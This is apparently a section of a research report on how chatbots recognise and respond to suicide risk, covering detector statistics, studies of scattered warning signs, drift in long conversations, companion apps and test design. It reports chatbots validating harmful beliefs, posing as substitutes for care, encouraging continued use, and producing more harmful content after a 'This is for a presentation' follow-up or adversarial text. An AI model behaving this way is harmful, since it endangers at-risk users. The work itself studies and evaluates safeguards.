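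McBain and colleagues put 30 hypothetical suicide-related questions, which clinicians had graded for risk, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, none of the three directly answered any question in the highest risk group. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the other levels, and were about as likely to answer a high-risk question directly as a very low-risk one. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. A direct answer can be appropriate, for example to a question about statistics, but the pattern suggests that these chatbots recognized a few forbidden requests and had no finer measure of risk. The grades also apply to the question rather than the person asking, who may be in danger even if the question is harmless.

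### Why the signs are hard to recognize

A single indirect sign is weak evidence. Suppose that 1.5 users in 1,000 are at risk and that bad sleep is three times as common among them as among everyone else. A user who mentions bad sleep then has about a 0.45% chance of being at risk. If a chatbot raised the subject of suicide with every such user, more than 99 in 100 of them would not be at risk.

Several signs together are much stronger. If a user shows five signs of this strength, and the signs are independent of one another, the odds multiply:

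odds = (0.0015 / 0.9985) × 3⁵ ≈ 0.37,

which is a probability of about 27%. Most clinicians would want to ask a person with that level of risk how they are. Real signs aren't independent, though. Flu also causes bad sleep, poor appetite and missed classes, so the true probability is lower, and working out how much lower requires an understanding of the person's situation.

Professionals also make the mistake of judging signs one at a time. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicides that found six cases where practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases, the police had assessed only the current incident. Chatbots face the same problem when a user spreads the signs over many turns.

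People also leave out important concerns. Peart and colleagues describe a study of 35 British general practice consultations in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Some people express distress mainly through physical complaints, and depression in men can appear as anger or risk-taking. Posts from a suicide forum will include few examples like these for training a detector, because people who post there have already decided to talk about suicide.

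The user's literal request makes an indirect disclosure even harder to recognize. When someone asks for help finding a new home for a dog, a good advertisement is nearly always the right answer, and training rewards models for completing such tasks. If the request is also a sign of risk and the model misses it, the response still looks like good service, because the user gets what they asked for, may thank the chatbot, and leaves no complaint in the log.

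A developer can make the model respond more strongly to scattered signs, but Peart and colleagues warn that it may then start interrupting people who mention a single late night. They recommend testing it on conversations whose mild remarks do not amount to a disclosure, even taken together.

### What a safety prompt did not fix

The best evidence on current models concerns teenagers. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between users aged 13 to 17 and 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions that varied, for example, in whether the teenager described a problem openly, only hinted at it or turned down help. A language model played the teenager, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies against a rubric) scored the chatbots on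 up to 22 criteria. One criterion was whether the chatbot recognized indirect risk factors when the user had not mentioned suicide.

The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a system prompt written for teenagers. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, discourage emotional dependence, and direct anyone in immediate danger to crisis services. Across all the criteria, the prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The rate fell from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence, but stayed at 52% for indirect suicide risk and close to 75% for responding properly to self-harm.

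An instruction can stop a chatbot from doing something specified, such as playing a romantic partner, but an instruction to respond to danger has no effect if the chatbot hasn't identified any. The hint used by Li and colleagues worked better, perhaps because it identified the particular user as being in distress. A deployed chatbot can get such a hint only from a detector, which faces the same problem of recognizing the distress.

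The 52% needs careful reading. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. Without the teen prompt, that happened in 225 of 435 combinations of chatbot and scenario. Each scenario had about nine versions on average. If the criterion applied in all nine and failures were independent, a failure rate of only 8% per conversation would be enough to produce 52%:

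1 − (1 − 0.08)⁹ ≈ 0.53.

Failures surely cluster in the harder scenarios, so the rate per conversation is probably well above 8%, but the exact rate can't be inferred from the published figure. An operator can still learn from the worst-case count how often a chatbot that handles one version of a situation will fail when the teenager behaves a little differently.

The grading adds some uncertainty. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 ratings, but most of those concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 ratings where it did apply, agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the conversations were simulated, and no teenagers checked whether the messages sounded real.

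Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying, which gives some idea of where the failures arise. In the first turn, the reasoning left out only 1% of the details that clinicians had marked as important. It treated 69% as a safety concern and mentioned the other 30% without connecting them to any risk. So the chatbots more often handled a warning sign as ordinary information than overlooked it.

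The relevant criterion was failed by 66% of replies when the reasoning did not identify a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan all the required steps, and 14% when it did both. Some of the drop to 14% may come from easier cases, and saved reasoning can be an incomplete record of what produced a reply. Even so, a developer who trains a model only to notice signs of risk should expect a modest gain.

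### One week, a million users

At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a service with 1,000,000 weekly users would have 1,500 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the service's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of either 99% or 99.9%.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk whom the system flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Users at risk whom it misses | 150 | 150 |
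| False alarms | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Precision | about 12% | about 57% |

Raising specificity by less than one percentage point removes nine in ten false alarms. If a flag only brings up a card with a phone number, an operator may accept the number of false alarms in the first column. If staff spend ten minutes reviewing each flag, the operator needs 47 full-time reviewers for the first column and ten for the second.

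Both columns may be optimistic. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* describes how Mixtral-8x7B, an early open model, and four experts rated 100 transcripts of real conversations from a crisis text line for young people. *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, which appears to be an appendix to the same study, gives the best prompting method a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 81% for high risk. Among the million users, only about three or four in every 1,000 flags from such a detector would be correct. The model is obsolete, and telling high risk from moderate risk among people who have all contacted a helpline is harder than finding high-risk people in general traffic. But 90% and 99% are assumptions, and an operator has to show that its own system reaches them.

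The 1,500 also undercounts the people at risk, because OpenAI's estimate covers explicit indicators. Suppose another 1,500 users show only indirect signs and the detector catches half of them. It then catches 2,100 of 3,000 people, a real sensitivity of 70%. The operator would still report 90% if it counted only the explicit cases.

### Counting people whom the system did not flag

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers need to read only flagged conversations. A random sample of 400 flags would be enough to estimate the 12% precision to within about three percentage points. This makes figures such as Colorado's proposed referral accuracy practical to report. Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because the missed users are among the 988,665 people the system did not flag. If the system missed 150 users, that would be about one in 6,600 of the people it did not flag.

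Suppose clinicians read the conversations of 3,000 unflagged users, chosen at random, and find no missed case. The 95% upper bound of 3/*n* for repeated runs of one conversation applies here too. It is approximately the share of missed cases, *r*, at which the chance of finding none, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

*r* = 3/*n* = 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

Among 988,665 people, 0.1% is about 989. The operator can therefore rule out more than 989 missed users, at 95% confidence, but nothing below that. Its sensitivity could be as low as

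1,350 / (1,350 + 989) ≈ 58%.

Finding no missed users in a sample is weak evidence that the detector misses few, because a much worse detector would often give the same result. If the population has 150 missed users, a sample of 3,000 will contain none of them about 63% of the time. If it has 338, which would mean a sensitivity of 80%, the sample will contain none about 36% of the time.

A useful estimate takes far more reading. To estimate the number of missed users to within 50%, reviewers would have to find about 15 of them, which means reading the conversations of about 100,000 users. At ten minutes per user, that would take eight reviewers a year. The result would place sensitivity between 86% and 95%.

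Even this assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. If a clinician wrongly sees risk in one harmless conversation in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will yield about three conversations wrongly counted as misses, while the expected number of real misses is below 0.5. A second reviewer can catch some of these errors, though clinicians will not always agree. Reviewers also cannot identify people who were suicidal but wrote nothing that showed it. The review also exposes the private conversations of thousands of users whom the system had not flagged, and the operator would have to justify this to them.

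### Finding more of the misses

Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on users whose scores fell just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 unflagged users are in this band and that 120 of the 150 missed users are among them. A sample of 2,000 from the band would then contain about 12 missed cases, where a random sample of the same size from all unflagged users would usually contain none. To estimate the total, the reviewers scale up each group separately:

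estimated misses = Σ *Nₕ* × *mₕ*/*nₕ*,

where *Nₕ* is the number of users in group *h*, *nₕ* the number sampled and *mₕ* the number of missed cases found. For the band, this gives 20,000 × 12/2,000 = 120.

If the reviewers use their remaining 1,000 readings on the other 968,665 users and find nothing, the upper bound for that group is 0.3%, or about 2,900 people. The operator now knows a lot about near misses, but less than before about everyone else. Indirect disclosures are likely to be in that larger group, because a detector that misses a sign gives the conversation a low score. Sampling near the threshold is therefore useful for collecting training examples and setting the threshold, but it is a poor way to establish sensitivity.

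A second detector can search the low scores too. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first detector finds 1,350 people at risk, a second finds 1,000, and 900 people are in both groups, with clinicians having confirmed every case. If the detectors work independently, the estimated total is

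1,350 × 1,000 / 900 = 1,500,

which implies 150 misses by the first detector. The 100 people whom only the second detector found are also real missed cases that engineers can study.

But detectors, like the layers of a chatbot's safeguard, tend to miss the same people. If the service had another 500 users whose signs neither detector could recognize, the estimate would still be 1,500. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests one kind of sign that different detectors may miss. Texts in which the speaker subtly identified with death produced the lowest scores across the models, although psychologists consider that association the most predictive of suicidal behavior. An operator can reduce the overlap in the detectors' errors, but not eliminate it, by making the second detector as different as possible from the first, for example by pairing a small classifier that reads single messages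 with a large reasoning model that reads whole conversations overnight.

Seeded tests are conversations that the operator writes and sends through the live system. They avoid the search for missed disclosures because the operator already knows which conversations contain signs of risk and only has to count how many of those the system flags. If it flags 270 of 300, its sensitivity on the test set is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 93%. The tests expose no user's private messages, and the operator can repeat them every week. The operator should keep them out of the human reviewers' queue so that they don't take time away from real cases.

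A detector's measured sensitivity depends on the mix of explicit and indirect disclosures in the test set. Suppose it catches 98% of explicit disclosures and 50% of indirect ones. If one seeded conversation in ten is indirect, its measured sensitivity is about 93%. If half are indirect, it is 74%. Nobody knows the right proportion for real users, because finding it would require counting the indirect disclosures that detectors miss. The operator should therefore report the two rates separately. Invented disclosures also contain only the signs their writers thought of, so a detector can do well on them and still miss other signs.

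Reports from users and families can reveal such signs. A parent who reads a daughter's conversations after a crisis may see the significance of a phrase that both the detector and a clinician missed. For each report, the operator can check whether its system flagged the user at the time. If it flagged 22 of 40 reported users, 55% might look like an estimate of sensitivity.

A miss rate estimated from reports by users and families would be biased, and the direction of the bias is uncertain. Families may be more likely to complain when the chatbot gave no help, which would make the detector look worse than it is. But many families never see the conversations, and a user who got a normal answer to an indirect disclosure may not realize that the chatbot missed anything. The number of reports also rises after news coverage and falls when the reporting form is hard to find, so an operator can't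 treat a month with few reports as evidence of fewer misses. Reports are most useful when examined individually, because the operator can trace each conversation through the system and find where the chatbot should have offered help.

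## What changes when the conversation is long?

A chatbot that responds well to single messages can still fail in a long conversation. It may not connect signs of distress that appear in separate messages, as when a user mentions a bad night, then a missed class, then a meal they couldn't bring themselves to eat. Its behavior may also change as the conversation grows, which is called multi-turn drift, and this can affect its response to even an explicit statement. A chatbot that would give a crisis number if a user mentioned suicide in the first message might, after 300 messages of role-play, respond to the same sentence in character.

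Engineers have to tell these problems apart because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Starting a new conversation removes any tone that built up in the old one, but it also discards the signs.

### Five remarks in 21 turns

In November 2026, Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published the most careful test yet of whether chatbots add up signs scattered across a conversation. They wrote a conversation of 21 turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply, in which the user wants help with everyday things like answering a friend or making a meal from pasta and an egg. They then created nine scenarios by adding five remarks that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, in a mild, medium or strong version. In the mild depression scenario, the user apologizes for being slow after sleeping badly, while in the strong one, the user can't sleep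 at all and feels wired. The other depression remarks concern appetite, concentration, motivation and withdrawal from people.

In half of the test conversations, all five remarks came in message 21. In the other half, one came in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Everything else the user wrote was identical and the conversations were equally long, so the comparison measures the effect of scattering the signs, separately from drift. Control conversations had none of these remarks.

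Three community mental health support workers from a London service helped write the remarks. Two of them then independently decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each scenario, using a five-level scale: no acknowledgement, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to get support, a firm instruction to get it, and putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower expectation in the other three. Scattering the remarks made almost no difference to the support workers' expectations, though one of them expected a weaker response in one scenario.

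The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026, and a language model graded the reply to message 21.

| Model | At least a gentle suggestion, remarks together | At least a gentle suggestion, remarks scattered | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
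| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |

Despite its 3% result, GPT-5.5 still suggested support in 71% of the scattered conversations, though usually more gently than the support workers wanted. It put safety before the task in only one of 270. By contrast, the share of Grok 4.3's replies that didn't acknowledge distress at all rose from 1% to 57%.

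Even with all five remarks in one message, four of the models met the standard in only 26% to 59% of conversations. The user never explicitly states a crisis in these remarks, and these models responded weakly to that kind of distress whether it came in one message or over several.

The experiment probably makes the scattered results look worse than they would be with a real person. Only the reply to message 21 counted, so a model could fail if it suggested a doctor after the fourth remark but not again after the fifth. The user's messages were also scripted, so if a model asked how the user was, the next message was another request rather than an answer. The researchers ran the models with no system prompt, with reasoning turned off, and without the classifiers and memory that a finished product may have.

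The conversations were all in English and in the voice of one young person, so the size of the effect could differ for other users. Because the scenarios cover depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, the percentages are not rates of missed suicide risk. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might have favored the two best models because they belong to the same family as it does. But it answered narrow yes-or-no questions, and its grades on a sample of 80 replies agreed closely with one researcher's (0.93, where 1 is perfect). Favoritism also couldn't explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse with scattered remarks than with the same remarks together.

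### Why the signs don't add up

In a 21-turn conversation, the model still receives everything the user has written. But training rewards it for completing the latest request, and if that request is for something to cook with an egg, a remark about sleep from 15 turns earlier is irrelevant to it.

Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' guidelines may strengthen this attention to the current task. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as they read it, the assistant should assume that users value kindness but never override what they have asked for. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should share information that a user would want but hasn't requested. This difference fits the ranking of the models but doesn't establish the cause, since the companies' training differs in many other ways. As a better test, the researchers propose running the scattered conversations on a single model with two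 system prompts, one telling it to attend to the user's wellbeing unasked and the other telling it to help only with the request.

They also suspect that developers have inherited a focus on acute crisis from mental health services. A company can write a policy for an explicit statement of suicidal intent, test the reply and defend it in court. Specifying in advance what a chatbot should do after five passing remarks is much harder. The New York and California laws reinforce this focus because their duties begin when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

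### The same messages in one prompt

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that gathering a user's messages together can help chatbots catch much of what they otherwise miss. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao through their consumer interfaces. They wrote eight five-message sequences, each rising from general distress to acute suicide risk. Three experts set the latest message by which a chatbot had to direct the user to suitable real-world help.

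The researchers presented each sequence in three ways. When they sent each message alone in a new conversation, the chatbots intervened in time in 10 of 24 cases (41.7%). In an ordinary continuous conversation, the chatbots did so in 12 (50.0%). When the researchers opened a new conversation at each step, listed everything the user had written so far and told the chatbot to consider all of it, the chatbots intervened in time in 21 (87.5%). By the third message, the chatbots had intervened appropriately in 11 cases with this combined prompt and in one case in the ordinary conversation.

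In an ordinary conversation, even with all the earlier messages, the chatbots did hardly better on average than when they saw each message alone. But the results varied widely between chatbots. Compared with the gathered prompt, Doubao lost seven of its eight sequences in the ordinary conversation and Gemini lost three, while ChatGPT gained one. The gathered prompt placed the signs side by side, left out the chatbot's own replies and added an instruction. The experiment can't show which of these changes helped, but an operator can copy all three without knowing.

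The gathered prompt might cause more false alarms, so the researchers checked this with four sequences in which the user was severely distressed but not suicidal. The chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 13 of 60 replies (21.7%) to the gathered prompt, 11 of 60 (18.3%) in ordinary conversation and 7 of 60 (11.7%) when messages were sent alone. Deployed chatbots already hold ordinary conversations, so the relevant increase is from 11 to 13. That increase is small, but four sequences are too few to be confident about it.

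### How behavior drifts

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In May 2026, it reported safer responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, measured drift more directly. They took 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, and inserted them after 0 to 200 speaker turns of therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Then 49 models and eight clinicians judged whether suicidal ideation was present. The score was F1, which is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high:

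F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

Scores fell in every family of models as the conversation got longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at 200 turns. But the task is easier than a chatbot's normal work because the researchers had told the models what to look for, whereas a chatbot that is helping with homework has to notice the statement unprompted.

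When the researchers extended the test to 1,500 turns for 12 of the best models, the decline depended on what the earlier conversation contained, not just on its length. It was greatest after adversarial text, which is designed to make a model misbehave.

This supports one explanation of drift, which is that the model tends to match the conversation's established tone. The text that a model continues includes its own earlier replies, which act as examples. After hundreds of flirtatious or despairing replies in character, another like them becomes very probable. The system prompt may still contain an instruction to step out of character when the user is in danger, but the prompt is now a few lines at the start of a very long text.

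When Kalinich and colleagues restated the instructions, the models typically recovered 89% of the loss on therapy transcripts but only 38% on adversarial conversations. Most of the decline in ordinary conversation therefore seems to come from the instructions losing influence, and the models can still recognize suicidal ideation when reminded to look for it. Restating the instructions helps less when the tone of the conversation works against them.

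Safety training may also contribute. If developers train mostly on short exchanges, which are cheaper to write and grade, a model gets little training in applying its safety rules after 500 turns. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate this effect from other causes.

In very long conversations, early warning signs may no longer reach the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. For example, a summary meant to help plan a trip will keep the dates but may well leave out that the user has stopped eating.

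### One percent per turn

Even a low rate of failure can add up over a long conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply in 1% of turns, and that each turn is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 turns is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%.

The turns in a conversation are unlikely to be independent. A chatbot that has misunderstood a user at turn 10 will probably still misunderstand them at turn 11, and its bad reply becomes part of the text from which it generates the next one. If a chatbot fails on 1% of turns in 50-turn conversations, the share of conversations containing a failure could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if the chatbot fails at every turn in one conversation out of 100 and never in the others, and 50% if no conversation has more than one failure. An operator who wants to know the share therefore has to count the conversations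 that contain a failure.

The rate may also drift upward as the conversation continues, in which case an average from short tests would be too low. But repetition can also help the user. Peart and colleagues cite a study by Judd and colleagues in which models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures, though 14% of replies still encouraged the user to keep interacting.

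*It is the journey not the destination*, an opinion article about mental health risks from chatbots, argues that a user can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people even when every reply looks acceptable. If so, an operator that only grades individual replies will miss the harm, and would need to look at how the person's use changes over weeks.

### Companion apps at two stages of a crisis

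A companion app's persona sets a tone before the user writes anything. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared such apps with general assistants in October 2026. They ran 960 conversations between public chatbots and simulated users who either had suicidal thoughts without a plan or were explicitly planning suicide. Every conversation had 20 turns, so the study can't show the effect of length, but it does show how finished products behave over a sustained exchange.

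A language model labeled harmful behavior in the chatbots' replies, such as validating harmful beliefs or offering the chatbot as a substitute for professional care. At least five such labels appeared in 77% of conversations with Replika and in 85% to 93% of those with three Character.AI personas, among which Therapist had the highest rate. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

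The companion apps did worse when the danger was greater. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful labels per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts to 18 with those who were planning suicide. The share of conversations in which the Character.AI personas fully recognized the risk fell from 62–88% to 17–28%. GPT-5.5 improved at the planning stage, where its share of conversations with five or more harmful labels fell from 23% to 10%. Recognizing the risk did not guarantee a safe response. Grok recognized it in 85% of its conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm.

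The exact counts are uncertain because the study does not report checking the model's labels against human labels, although six experts reviewed the label definitions. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the grader may react more strongly to the more explicit language of the planning stage. But the gap between 10% and 93% is probably too wide for such errors to explain.

GPT-5.5 fully recognized the risk in at least 98% of these conversations, but met the support workers' standard in only 3% of the Oxford conversations with scattered remarks. Although the studies used different scales, an operator that read only the crisis results before licensing the model would have a poor idea of how it responds to less obvious distress.

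### Keeping a record of the signs

A running risk record, similar to the safety summaries OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, could help with both accumulation and drift. After each user message, a separate model looks for signs of distress and records each one with the date, the user's words, and whether the chatbot has asked about it. With every new message, the software gives the main model this record and instructions for responding. The record is stored outside the conversation, so it remains when the software drops old messages.

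Peart and colleagues propose testing a similar record, a summary of what the user has mentioned about their wellbeing. The experiment by Liu and colleagues with a gathered prompt suggests that such a record would help with signs scattered across a conversation, and the experiment with restated instructions suggests that it would help with drift. However, neither experiment tested a record that the model compiled itself, and a model can miss a weak sign when compiling one.

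A conversation-level classifier reads the whole exchange and scores it. It can start fresh each time, with its own instructions, and doesn't have to continue in the chatbot's persona. The drawback is cost. If it rereads everything after each turn, a conversation of *n* turns requires it to process

*n*(*n* + 1)/2

turns in total, which is 20,100 for a conversation of 200 turns. Running it after every tenth turn reduces this to 2,100, but the classifier may then notice a danger up to nine turns late. One solution is to run a cheap check on every message and let any sign trigger a full reading. The classifier can lose accuracy on long transcripts too, so an operator should test it at the lengths its users actually reach.

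Signs in the record also need to expire. Suppose someone who is not at risk chats every day and mentions something mild, such as a bad night, on 2% of days. If the chatbot raises the subject of suicide after three signs and signs never expire, it will raise it with about 98% of such people within a year. If signs expire after two weeks, the chance that the record holds three on any given day is about 1 in 400. But a two-week limit would also erase the early signs of a decline that takes three months. A better rule might let mild signs expire quickly and keep serious ones for longer. The right periods are unknown, so an operator would have to choose them with clinicians and test them on both ordinary and worrying conversations.

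### The cost of remembering

Signs can also be spread over several conversations, and a chatbot can combine them only if the operator keeps information between sessions. A dated record of past detections would require keeping fairly little information. But it wouldn't help with the kind of distress in the Oxford scenarios, because none of those remarks would count as a detection on its own. To combine them, the operator has to store weak signs about people who mostly turn out to be fine.

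Such a list is in some ways more sensitive than the transcripts it comes from, since anyone who obtains it can see a person's worst moments without searching for them. The danger may also come from someone at home, such as a controlling partner who is looking at the screen when the chatbot brings up what a woman said about him a week earlier. On a shared account, the software could also mistake one person's insomnia and another's hopelessness for signs from a single user.

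Peart and colleagues suggest an optional safeguarding mode that users would turn on after learning what it stores and reuses. This respects the user's choice, but it would probably miss many of the people who need it most, since some users choose a chatbot because they fear what a professional might do with what they disclose.

Under Colorado's draft rules, the duty to escalate repeated indicators requires an operator to keep some record of earlier conversations. But the Colorado Department of Law's August draft sets no time period in its definition of these indicators, so it is unclear whether two expressions of suicidal thoughts eleven months apart would count.

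The definition also leaves unclear whether weak signs count. It covers recurring indications of suicidal ideation or self-harm risk, such as a user expressing a passive wish to be dead on three evenings. It applies less clearly to a user who mentions bad sleep on Monday, missed classes on Wednesday and being a burden on Friday, because nothing has recurred and no single remark clearly indicates suicide risk. An operator could argue that its duty to escalate never arose.

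The draft's reporting rules come closer to covering that user, but they only suggest that an operator explain how it tracks suicide and self-harm risk that builds up over repeated interactions. The operator must, however, explain in its report how its protections for minors against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence account for risks that build up over time. The department could make the suicide and self-harm explanation mandatory too by moving a few words.

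The August draft would also turn memory off by default for minors, so the service wouldn't retain information from earlier sessions. Under an exception, the privacy rule doesn't require an operator to delete data it keeps for the minimum period necessary to meet a safety obligation, including safeguarding a minor. This seems to allow a risk record, though the exception mentions only deletion, not collection, and doesn't define the minimum period. The safest design would store the record separately from the memory that personalizes conversations, use it only for safeguarding, and give each entry an expiry date. The operator could then keep a record that a 15-year-old's conversation was worrying, even though the companion couldn't draw on that conversation the next day.

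## How should a test be designed so that its result can be trusted?

A model such as GPT-5.5 can respond very well when a crisis is explicit and badly when the signs are scattered, so a test result depends on what the tester chose to measure. Anyone testing a chatbot's safeguards has to decide whether to test the model alone or the live product, who plays the user, what counts as a pass, who grades, and how many conversations to run. Each choice affects which failures the test can detect.

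VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a good worked example because its makers published the code, the scoring guide and a study that checked the grading. Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care through employers and health plans, set out the idea in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) and collected public comments for 60 days. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot replies, and a second language model grades the conversation.

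### The model or the product

VERA-MH tests the chatbot through its API and evaluates only the text that comes back. The test is cheap (about $220 per chatbot, by its developers' estimate), and a chatbot company can run it before release. It also makes models easy to compare, since no company's banner or system prompt affects the results.

But the statutes regulate what operators offer to the public, and VERA-MH doesn't measure pop-ups, timers or anything that staff do outside the conversation. An app gets no credit for a classifier that reliably displays a crisis card. A companion app can also license a model with an excellent score and then add a persona that makes its responses worse. Testing the model with the app's system prompt would reveal this, but outsiders often don't have the prompt. Many of the prompts that companies use for children are proprietary, so Mock and colleagues tried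 to imitate them.

A test of the live product includes all of these parts, but it is slower, and the tester needs a fresh account for each conversation so that the chatbot's memory of one test doesn't affect the next. Failures are also harder to trace, because the tester can see that a referral is missing but not which layer should have produced it. An operator therefore needs the product test to support a legal claim and the model test to find the fault.

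### Who plays the user

With a fixed script, every chatbot gets the same words, so a difference between two chatbots' responses can't come from the user. The Oxford researchers used a script for this reason, but a scripted user can't answer the chatbot's questions.

A test can use simulated users, who respond to what the chatbot says. VERA-MH has 100 personas, which differ in age, money worries, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and how readily they disclose them. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium and 30 at low, and the other ten are at no risk and serve as controls. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each persona. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model playing the users to write as the persona would and to end the conversation if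 the chatbot stopped being useful.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians checked an earlier version with ten personas. They rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.89 out of 5 on average. A more serious problem is that their rating of how much a user disclosed matched the persona's instructions only 36.5% of the time. A persona instructed to hint at suicide risk might disclose it outright. A tester who wants a separate result for indirect disclosures should therefore have someone label the finished conversations rather than rely on the personas' instructions.

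Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than real people. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of therapy-style conversations developed at the health company Sword Health. Psychologists involved in the work noticed that the simulated patients shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on tasks unrelated to mental health. The simulators were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people.

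Simulated users can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, in retail tasks, tests with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points. Testers should use at least two models to play the user and report the results for each separately.

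*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) treats the failures found in simulation as a lower bound on the real risk. This seems right, because the chatbot really wrote any harmful reply the test found, even if the user was simulated, whereas a clean result may only mean that the simulation left out the hard cases.

### 20,000 real conversations

Real conversations contain things that no test writer would think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who invented a private code of shapes and colors to represent self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources.

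The chatbot was Ash, a mental health product made by the New York company Slingshot AI. The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They counted a failure when a user expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither the model nor the classifier's banner provided crisis resources.

A language model read every conversation four times. In September, it flagged 576 conversations at least once, and Ash's classifier had already caught 300 of them. Psychologists read the other 276 and confirmed a risk in 45. Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of those. Reviewing every conversation with at least one flag was more than the clinicians could keep up with, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four. That rule flagged 224 conversations, and the classifier had already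 caught 156 of them. The psychologists confirmed a risk in 35 of the remaining 68, and all 35 users had received crisis resources.

So the audit found three failures, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent. The failure rate depends on what one divides by.

| Three failures out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 conversations that the language model flagged | 0.38% |
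| The 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues' headline figure is that Ash failed in 0.38% of 800 conversations, but 264 of those conversations turned out to be harmless, so they contained no risk to miss. If every detection by the classifier was correct, the other 536 flagged conversations involved real risk, and Ash failed in 0.56% of them. This rate still excludes any risk that the language model didn't detect.

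To look for such cases, clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing what the software had decided. Six contained a risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the 3/*n* rule, fewer than 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed case, at 95% confidence. This is correct, but 594 of the 600 could not have contained one. For users at risk the sample size is six, and the failure rate among them could be as high as

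1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

The study also tested Ash in simulations. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each repeated 100 times, Ash produced harmful content in 6.2% of replies, compared with 17% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Ash's rate rose to 12.3% after the follow-up "This is for a presentation". On two other published tests, nearly every model scored close to 100%, so those tests could no longer be used to distinguish between them.

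The 6.2% from the simulated tests and the 0.38% from the audit measure different failures, harmful content in one case and missing crisis resources in the other. The simulated tests also used the model alone, while the audit covered the product with its classifier and banner. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that simulated tests exaggerate the danger. Nobody audited the general-purpose models' real conversations, so the study also can't show that Ash does better than they do in everyday use.

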